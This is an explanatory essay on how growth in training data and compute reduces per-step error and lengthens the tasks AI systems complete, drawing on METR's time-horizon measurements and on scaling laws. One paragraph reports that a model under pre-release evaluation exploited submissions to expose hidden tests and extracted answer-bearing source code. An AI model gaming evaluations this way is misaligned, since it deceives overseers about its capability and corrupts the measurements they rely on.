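# How growth in data and compute affects per-step success and the length of tasks AI systems can complete

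## Task length, steps and training inputs: the background

Developers have trained each generation of large AI models on several times more data and computation than the one before, and over the same years the models have completed longer and longer tasks. The usual measure of this task length is the task horizon, or time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published such estimates since 2025. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of them: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

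Results on short tests look much less impressive. On a test of single questions, accuracy tends to rise by a fixed number of percentage points each time developers multiply data and compute by a fixed factor. If a tenfold increase adds five points, going from 60% to 65% takes ten times the original data and compute, and reaching 75% takes a thousand times. People who look at these curves often conclude that further scaling will soon stop being worth the money, even though the length of feasible tasks has kept doubling.

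One family of arguments reconciles the two facts through the chance that a model gets a single step of a task right. A long task contains many steps, and one bad error can make the whole task fail, so halving the per-step error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete in a row. Going from 98% to 99% on a short test takes a lot of extra data and compute, but it halves the remaining errors.

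### How METR measures a task horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single actions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 come from a suite called HCAST and take 1 minute to 30 hours, and 7 are research-engineering problems that take eight hours each. One three-second task is to identify which of four file names is a shell script. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips.

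Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average then made over 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no such times and used their own estimates.

The models attempted each task about eight times, working through a scaffold (software that gives a model tools and passes the results back to it). Kwa and colleagues turned every score into a plain success or failure, with human performance as the threshold, and fitted a logistic curve for each model in the logarithm of human time. Written out, the curve is

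$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$ the formula gives one half. The odds of success are $(h/t)^{\beta}$, so doubling the length of a task always divides the odds by the same factor, $2^{\beta}$.

The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where the odds of success are four to one, which is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of roughly 0.8 to 1. With $\beta=1$, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 99% at about 73 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's public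 tracker, explains that they would require many more very short tasks and would be far more sensitive to a few broken ones.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could split them among many workers. Debugging a complex system, however, is one long task, because each fix exposes the next problem.

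Much of the variation behind the 50% success rate is also between tasks of similar length, rather than between attempts at the same task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with one fixed error rate per minute of human work would not produce that pattern.

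Success on a task can be hard to establish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and in another task extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same scaffold, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the cheating attempts.

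### The current level, and whose time it is

METR's newest measurements, dated 20 November 2026, appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is probably very uncertain, because the estimates just before it were. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate, and in May METR warned on its tracker that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it then used.

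The reason is a shortage of long tasks. For a January 2026 revision, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. The revision as a whole raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Kwa and colleagues had already cautioned that the choice of tasks moves all models' horizons up or down together, so they trusted the slope of the trend more than any one model's value.

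The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success matched the contractors' times. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

This partly explains what would otherwise look like a serious conflict with OpenAI's results. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on internal research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The task length at which the agents succeed half the time is therefore around two or three hours, far short of a week. But if OpenAI's estimates refer to people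 who know the code, a 40-hour week of contractor time is equivalent to between 2 and 8 hours on the same scale, and the two results are compatible.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. These horizons are 41 and 33 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates imply, and the yardstick alone does not explain the gap. The benchmark-based estimates are extrapolated from a general capability index, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. Shorter horizons are still believable, since Kwa and colleagues also found lower success on "messier" tasks of equal length.

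### The inputs

Dataset size is the amount of material a model learns from, usually counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). Model size is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so doubling both the data and the parameters quadruples the compute.

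Algorithms are the training methods and model design. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute. Researchers express this as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. Two developers with the same number of chips can therefore differ a good deal in effective compute.

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to success. According to MIT Technology Review, as relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The tasks in METR's original suite are scored automatically, so they suit this kind of training.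 In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires judgement, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. More of it allows longer reasoning, more checking and more attempts. METR limits the tokens and time in its runs, so a measured horizon applies to a model with a particular scaffold and a particular token and time budget.

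### Kinds of growth

Most disagreements about these trends are about what is growing with respect to what. Calling growth "linear" or "exponential" means little without naming the variable it is measured against. The series below are invented.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each equal step in the variable adds a fixed amount | Task horizon in successive years: 1, 2, 3, 4 hours |
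| Log-linear | Multiplying the input by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount | Compute of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 units; accuracy of 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% |
| Power law | Multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor | Compute of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 units; per-step error of 8%, 4%, 2%, 1% |
| Exponential | Each equal step in the variable multiplies the output by a fixed factor | Task horizon in successive years: 1, 2, 4, 8 hours |
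| Super-exponential | Each doubling takes less time, or less input, than the one before | Task horizon in successive years: 1, 2, 8, 64 hours |

Exponential growth is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis and dates on the horizontal axis, while super-exponential growth bends upwards. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the slope of that line is the exponent. Economists call this exponent an elasticity. When the output is the task horizon, the elasticity is the percentage change in horizon for a 1% change in the input. If the horizon doubled with every tenfold increase in compute, the elasticity would be about 0.3.

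The same growth can be a power law in compute and exponential in time. If developers quadruple their compute every year and the horizon is a power law in compute with an elasticity of 0.5, the horizon doubles every year, although each doubling requires four times as much compute as the last. Under a log-linear relation, the same growth in compute adds a fixed amount every year, so progress is linear in time. Log-linear gains in accuracy must eventually stop, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Near that ceiling, the error rate is more useful to track because it can keep halving.

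### From inputs to a forecast

An argument that runs from data and compute to a date for some future capability has four links:

1. how fast developers increase the inputs over calendar time;
2. how much a given increase in inputs lowers the per-step error;
3. how much a given fall in per-step error lengthens the task horizon;
4. when the horizon, growing at the resulting rate, reaches the length of task that matters.

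In another invented example, compute quadruples every year and the per-step error falls with the square root of compute, so the error halves and the horizon doubles every year. A model that handles a 40-hour task today is about two doublings, or two years, from handling a working month of 167 hours. If the error falls only with the fourth root of compute, the horizon doubles every two years and the model needs about four years. It also needs about four years if the square root holds but compute only doubles each year. These last two cases look the same on a chart of horizon against date, but increasing spending on compute by the same factor would lengthen the horizon more in the second.

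Kwa and colleagues forecast without the two middle links, by fitting the logarithm of the horizon to models' release dates and extending the line. A working month is 91 times the 110-minute horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Reaching it would take six and a half doublings, or until the end of 2028 at their estimate of 207 days per doubling. Allowing for uncertainty in the trend, they gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month in the spring of 2027.

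Extrapolating the past trend in task length assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue as before. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* disputes this for the recent, faster growth, and predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. Judging such a claim requires per-step success rates, which link training inputs to task length. METR's data don't provide these rates directly, because they measure tasks in human minutes and don't count steps.

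The case for thinking in steps began with the observation, in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single one. A step is an idealised part of the task that has to go right. Converting minutes to steps assumes that an hour of human work contains about the same number of steps in short tasks and long ones. In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues also attribute part of the growth in time horizons to models adapting better to their own mistakes. A mistake that the model repairs takes extra time but doesn't make the task fail.

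## How per-step success determines the length of a feasible task

The simplest way to count steps is to treat a task as a chain of $k$ of them and make two assumptions. Each step succeeds with the same probability $p$, regardless of how the others went, and a single error anywhere makes the whole task fail. An AI model then has to get every step right, so its chance of completing the task is $p$ multiplied by itself $k$ times:

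$$P(\text{success on } k \text{ steps}) = p^k$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

To find the horizon at a success rate $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms of both sides, which gives $H \ln p = \ln s$ and therefore

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \approx \frac{\ln(1/s)}{1-p}$$

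The approximation works because $\ln p$ is close to $-(1-p)$ when $p$ is near 1. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Arun, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves this result as Proposition 1. The paper rounds the answer up to a whole number because it defines the horizon as the first step at which success drops below $s$. At 90% per step, for example, the formula gives a 50% horizon of 6.6 steps. The model completes six steps 53% of the time and seven steps 48% of the time.

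For the 50% horizon, $\ln(1/s)$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so the horizon is about 0.69 divided by the per-step error. That gives 69 steps at an error of 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%. (The approximation is always about a third of a step too high, which only matters for very short tasks.) Whatever the per-step error, a model would make about 0.69 errors on average over a task as long as its horizon, so halving the error doubles the horizon.

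Choosing a different success rate changes only the allowance, which is 0.22 errors for the 80% horizon and 0.01 for the 99% horizon. The 50% horizon is therefore 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon and 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, whatever $p$ is. In METR's 2025 data, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, which suggests that real success rates fall more gradually with length than the formula predicts.

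Real steps also differ in difficulty. If any error still makes the whole task fail, the chance of success is the product of the step probabilities, and a single step with a 50% chance reduces it as much as 69 steps at 99%. A model cannot complete a task that includes a step it cannot do, however short the task is.

The size of a step is also a choice. Cutting every step into ten smaller ones makes the per-step error about ten times lower and the horizon ten times longer in steps, but doesn't change the length of the task in hours. So a per-step error of 1% means little unless we know what the step is, and errors from two studies with different steps aren't comparable. The ratio between two models' errors on the same steps is much more informative, because under the formula their horizons differ by the same factor.

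### Equal additions to accuracy and equal cuts in error

"Steady progress" in per-step success can mean that $p$ rises by the same amount every period, or that the error falls by the same factor every period. The table shows the 50% horizon, in steps, of a hypothetical model in each case, with the same starting point.

| Period | $p$, adding 0.02 each time | Horizon | $p$, halving the error each time | Horizon |
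|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 6.6 | 0.90 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 8.3 | 0.95 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 11.2 | 0.975 | 27.4 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 17.0 | 0.9875 | 55.1 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 34.3 | 0.99375 | 110.6 |
| 5 | 1.00 | unlimited | 0.996875 | 221.5 |

If $p$ starts at 0.90 and rises by two percentage points each period, the horizon grows by 26% in the first period, 35% in the second, 52% in the third and 102% in the fourth. It becomes infinite in the fifth, when the error rate reaches zero. Growth is super-exponential in calendar time because the same two points remove a fifth of the remaining errors when $p$ is 0.90 and all of them when $p$ is 0.98.

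If the error halves every period, the horizon doubles every period, so it grows exponentially in calendar time. The additions to $p$ meanwhile shrink from 5 percentage points to 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, so on a chart of accuracy the model would appear to be running out of room for improvement.

The super-exponential path, the one with equal additions, trails the other at periods 1 to 4 and overtakes it only in the last fifth of the final period, when its error is already below 0.4%. So a straight-line rise in per-step accuracy so far is weak evidence that task length is about to explode. That would require the line to stay straight all the way to 100%, and any source of error that training cannot remove would bend it before it got there.

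Arun and colleagues turn the question around and ask what $p$ would have to do for the horizon to keep doubling at a constant rate. If the horizon is one step at time zero and $t$ counts doublings, then $H = 2^t$. Putting this into the formula for the 50% horizon gives

$$p(t) = 2^{-1/2^t}$$

The required per-step accuracy rises from 50% for a one-step task to 71% for two steps, 84% for four, 92% for eight and 96% for sixteen. The first doubling requires an increase of 21 percentage points, while the tenth, from 512 to 1,024 steps, requires only 0.07 points. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, ten doublings take a little under six years.

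For a different starting horizon $H_0$ and a doubling time $d$, the same reasoning gives $p(t) = 2^{-1/(H_0 2^{t/d})}$, with $t$ now in calendar time. This is the per-step accuracy a model would need for its horizon to keep doubling on that schedule, not a prediction that it will get there. Task length can therefore grow exponentially even as gains in per-step accuracy shrink.

If every minute of human work contained exactly one step, METR's estimate of a 4-minute horizon for GPT-4 would correspond to a per-step error of about 16%, o1's 40 minutes to 1.7%, GPT-5's three hours to 0.4% and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 0.1%. Accuracy would have risen by 14 points in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, and by 0.3 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. The one-minute step is arbitrary, but a smaller step would leave the ratios between the errors almost unchanged. If the formula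 is right, the 180-fold increase in horizon from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 needed a roughly 170-fold fall in the error rate.

### Compounding error as a case against language models

The best-known use of this arithmetic was pessimistic. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at New York University and Meta, presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, a debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. An autoregressive model produces one token at a time, basing each on the tokens before it, including its own mistakes.

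LeCun (2024) repeated the argument in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. If each token has probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which is $p^k$ with tokens as the steps. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and proposed systems that plan their actions with a learned model of the world.

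Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and calculates the half-life, the length at which the chance of a fully correct answer falls to one half. It is about 70 tokens if $e$ is 1% and 700 tokens if $e$ is 0.1%. For a 100,000-token answer to have an even chance of being correct, there can be at most about seven fatal errors per million tokens. This is less demanding than it would be if every token were a separate chance to go wrong, because many tokens are harmless choices of wording and $e$ counts only the ones that put a correct answer beyond reach.

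The exponential in LeCun's argument describes how one model's success rate falls as its answer gets longer. For any fixed $e$ above zero, success eventually goes to zero, as it would for a person who made unrecoverable errors at a constant rate. But the formula doesn't limit how low $e$ can be in future models. To conclude that this kind of model is "doomed", LeCun must also assume that its error rate can't fall far enough for the tasks people care about.

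The formula's other weak point is its pair of assumptions. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes the bound as tight when errors are independent and loose otherwise. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* objects that a model writing out its reasoning can notice and revise a wrong answer, so the chance of error falls as the text gets longer. However, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a hazard rate that rises as agents work, which would make the formula overestimate their success.

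The constant-error assumption holds well for some tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that assigns the individual steps of a long puzzle to agents. The researchers estimated $p$ by running the system on a random subset of steps, then used this estimate to predict success and cost before paying for a full run. The per-step error stayed stable as they added disks to lengthen the puzzle. Without any way of catching errors, a 50% chance of completing a million steps correctly would require a per-step error of about 0.7 in a million.

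*Contra LeCun* also quotes a commenter called Razied, who summarized LeCun's argument and agreed with it. Razied wrote that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat but would "merely" double the length of a model's coherent output. Others later used the same relation to argue for more scaling. How much a doubling matters depends on how hard it is to halve the error rate and how many times developers can do it again.

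### Compounding error as a case for scaling

In the LessWrong post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, shash42 made the optimistic case. There, shash42 argued against treating log-linear gains in accuracy as a reason to stop scaling, because such gains appear on benchmarks with one or a few steps, whereas much of the economic value of AI lies in long tasks such as programming and research. The post made the same two assumptions as above and proposed tracking success on $k$-step tasks instead.

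The first version of the post wrongly claimed that $k$-step success improves exponentially. A commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that for a fixed number of steps $k$, success is $p^k$, which is only polynomial in the per-step accuracy $p$. The longest feasible $k$ at a fixed success rate does grow faster than linearly in $p$, because it is proportional to $1/\ln(1/p)$. (This holds only when $p$ is above about 14%, but below that the 50% horizon is a fraction of a step.) The author agreed that the intended claim was about the longest feasible $k$ and corrected the post. The comment also corrected a statement that METR had found linear growth in task length over time, when METR had found exponential growth.

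The effect of per-step success on task completion is exponential in the number of steps. Raising per-step success from 98% to 99% multiplies the chance of completing a $k$-step task by $(0.99/0.98)^k$. This is an 11% improvement on 10 steps, a factor of 2.8 on 100 steps and a factor of about 160 on 500 steps. But at 500 steps, the success rate rises only from 0.004% to 0.7%, and almost nobody would pay for a system with either rate. The horizon is a better summary because it shows the task lengths at which the gain makes a task feasible.

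*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* has a milder form of the same confusion. In the abstract, Arun and colleagues write that marginal gains in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential improvements in task length. In the body, they correctly describe the horizon's growth with step accuracy as hyperbolic. If the horizon were exponential in $p$, each extra percentage point would multiply it by the same factor. Instead, going from 90% to 91% multiplies it by 1.12, from 98% to 99% multiplies it by 2, and from 99% to 100% makes it infinite.

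Their appendix gives the slope of this curve near $p=1$, which is approximately

$$\frac{dH_{0.5}}{dp} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{(1-p)^2}$$

The slope of feasible task length against per-step accuracy is about 0.7 steps per percentage point at 90% accuracy and about 17 at 98%. The slope gives a good estimate only for changes that are small compared with the remaining error. Going from 98% to 99% adds 35 steps, because the curve gets steeper along the way.

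The horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the per-step error rate, so a 1% relative cut in errors lengthens it by about 1% whether the model starts at 90% or 99.9% accuracy. Each percentage point of accuracy adds more to the horizon near the top only because it removes a larger share of the remaining errors. The horizon grows exponentially over calendar time if the error rate falls by a constant factor each year, which depends on how models improve.

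Nostalgebraist also suggested doing this kind of analysis in log-odds rather than in $p$. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of getting a step right, $p/(1-p)$, which are 9 to 1 at 90% and 99 to 1 at 99%. For high $p$, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 times the odds, so adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. In the table above, the log-odds rise by close to 0.7 in every period when errors halve. When $p$ rises by equal amounts, they rise by 0.24, 0.31, 0.43 and 0.71, then become infinite when $p$ reaches 1. A straight-line trend in log-odds can continue indefinitely because log-odds have no upper limit, while $p$ can't exceed 1.

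This also reveals a problem with the explanation nostalgebraist sketched for METR's trend. He guessed that one-step success had been rising at least linearly in time, because inputs such as dataset size had been growing faster than linearly. Horizons would then grow faster than linearly, as he pointed out, but not necessarily exponentially. A strictly linear rise in $p$ would produce the first path in the table, where each doubling takes less time than the last. If the formula holds and the horizon has really grown exponentially in calendar time, then additions to $p$ must have been shrinking. Whether growth in inputs produces that pattern is an empirical question.

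### How much a short test can reveal

The same steepness makes it hard to infer a horizon from a short test. If a model makes one error in 1,000 independent test steps, the best estimate of its 50% horizon is about 700 steps. But the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from roughly 0.003% to 0.56%, which corresponds to horizons from about 27,000 steps down to 120. Wrong answer keys also distort the estimate. If 2% of them are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, which gives a horizon of only 34 steps under the formula.

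Testing actions one at a time can miss a large difference in what two agents do over a long task. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with many turns. The base model gave the trained model's individual actions about the same likelihood as its own. Over a complete successful run, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities added up to about 228, compared with 26 for the base model's own successful runs. The base model was thus extremely unlikely to produce the trained model's whole sequence, even though each action in it looked plausible. This probability can't be used as $p^k$ in the formula, because it covers only one particular sequence and the base model might succeed by another route.

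### What the formula implies about the return on compute

Arun and colleagues argue that short benchmarks may be a misleading guide to further investment, because the value of an AI agent may depend on the length of task it can complete, just as employers often pay people for their time. The compounding formula supports the claim about short benchmarks.

Whether a longer horizon is worth its cost depends on the price of compute and the value of longer tasks, which the formula doesn't include. If the per-step error halves with each tenfold increase in compute, a horizon eight times longer takes a thousand times the compute. If value is proportional to task length, each additional dollar then adds less value than the last. The investment may still be worthwhile if longer tasks are disproportionately valuable, or if the initial cost is small compared with the value.

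Strictly log-linear gains in accuracy would lengthen the horizon much faster. If each tenfold increase in compute added five percentage points, the first would take a model from 90% to 95% and double its horizon, and the second would eliminate its errors. The case for scaling therefore depends heavily on the shape of the accuracy curve near 100%, where a few tenths of a point can raise the horizon from a hundred steps to several hundred. The relevant quantity is how much more data and compute it takes to halve the remaining errors.

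## How data and compute reduce the per-step error

Most of the evidence on how data and compute reduce error concerns loss, a simpler quantity than per-step success. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over text it hasn't trained on. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Loss changes smoothly as models grow, and researchers can calculate it without designing a test.

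### Scaling laws for loss

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in each input when the other inputs weren't limiting performance, with exponents of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95, and doubling the compute multiplies it by 0.97. Halving the loss through compute alone would take 20 doublings, or about a million times as much.

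These formulas have no floor, so they allow the loss to fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data but wrote that it had to come eventually. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor explicitly:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because most sentences can reasonably continue in several ways. The other two terms are the extra loss from finite model size and finite data, and together they make up the reducible loss.

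Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to over 400 models and concluded that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained with the same compute on 300 billion tokens.

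The published numbers were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded its exponents enough to bias predictions. The last two rows below are calculated from the exponents. If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and tokens, both reducible terms fall as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, where $C$ is training compute.

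| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Resulting exponent for compute | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Increase in compute that halves the reducible loss | about 90 times | about 49 times |

Under the corrected fit, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible, meaning that a perfect predictor would avoid it. Using 49 times as much compute would halve the reducible loss, but the change would be barely visible on a chart of total loss, which would fall only to about 1.90.

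The most recent check on the practical advice, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its balance between model size and data. Extrapolated losses are much less certain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for parameter values that fit each set at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. They then extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute in the set. Equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread came from poor optimisation, but on synthetic data even fits within 1% of the best possible one gave estimates that differed 75-fold. The figures of 49 and 90 are therefore both rough, especially for models much larger than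 the ones in the data.

### From loss to task error

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper from MIT, connect these laws to success on tasks. They start from the reducible loss, $AC^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ now the exponent for compute. If this is roughly the negative logarithm of the chance of getting one token right, and a question requires $T$ tokens that must all be right, then

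$$\text{accuracy}(C) = \left(e^{-AC^{-\alpha}}\right)^{T} = e^{-AC^{-\alpha}T}$$

When $x$ is small, $e^{-x}$ is close to $1-x$, so the error rate is approximately $AC^{-\alpha}T$. Error then falls as a power law in compute, and halving it takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate this factor at roughly 90, using the original Chinchilla exponents. With the corrected exponents, it is about 49.

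Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. With an exponent of 0.155, a tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy from 37% to 50%, from 90% to 93%, or from 99% to 99.3%. In the middle of this range, accuracy rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Near the top, accuracy gains shrink, but each tenfold increase in compute still cuts the error by 30%.

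If we treat the question as one step of a longer task, the formula also gives the horizon. The compounding formula divides $\ln 2$ by the negative logarithm of per-step success, which here is exactly $AC^{-\alpha}T$, so

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 2}{AT}\,C^{\alpha}$$

The horizon in steps thus grows as a power of compute, with the same exponent as the loss law, about 0.15 to 0.18. Doubling compute would lengthen the horizon by 11% to 13%.

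The step from loss to mistakes is the weak part of this derivation. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, while success on a task may depend on a few difficult tokens, and many wordings may work for the rest. Taken literally, Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.16 would mean that it gets each token right 85% of the time and a ten-token answer right about 21% of the time, whatever the question. The constant $A$ must therefore differ between tasks. The exponent might differ too, and the conclusions about compute depend mainly on the exponent.

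### Fitting accuracy directly

Researchers can also skip the loss and fit benchmark accuracy to compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with 130 training experiments on models of up to 17 billion parameters. On twelve benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, they fitted

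$$-\log(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

after correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing. This is the same curve that Fogelson and colleagues derived, with $T$ absorbed into the constant. Krajewski and colleagues estimated it from smaller training runs and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Their predictions were off by about two percentage points on average. Procedures that first predicted the loss and then converted it to accuracy did worse, because errors in the first stage carried over into the second. This supports the shape of the MIT formula, but it also suggests caution about taking the exponent from loss.

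An error of two percentage points is small when predicting a benchmark score, but it can halve the predicted horizon, as when per-step success is 98% and the prediction is 96%. The larger models in the test also scored well below the levels that long tasks require. The ratio of absolute to relative errors implies that their accuracies ranged from roughly 10% to a little over 90%, so the fits do not show whether error keeps falling at the same rate as accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%.

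The content of the dataset matters as well as its size. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4, a collection of web text, instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics, the models performed at chance level on the code and mathematics tests. More web text would have improved their general accuracy but not their ability to write code. The fits cover only the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning.

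### How fast the inputs have grown

Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2022 study's estimate that training compute at the frontier has grown by about 4.1 times a year. They attribute a factor of 1.36 a year to cheaper computation and the remaining factor of three to higher spending. For better algorithms and data, they use a 2024 estimate of 2.8 times a year. Multiplying 4.1 by 2.8 gives growth in effective compute of about 11.5 times a year.

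In *The Scaling Paradox*, a January 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord uses similar figures. Compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve about threefold, and the product of the two grows about twelvefold. His estimates for individual models roughly match the compute figure. Training took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations for GPT-3 in 2020 and $2\times10^{25}$ for GPT-4 in 2023, which is growth of a little over fourfold a year. These estimates agree, but they mostly describe the years before 2025 and partly rest on the same data, so the current rate could be quite different.

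Dataset size has grown less steadily. Hoffmann and colleagues list 300 billion training tokens for both GPT-3 and Gopher, and 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla, so dataset size barely changed between the first two models and then grew nearly fivefold. If developers follow the Chinchilla advice, data should grow with roughly the square root of compute, so it would roughly double each year if compute quadrupled each year. Under the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues, it would grow by a factor of only about 1.5 each year.

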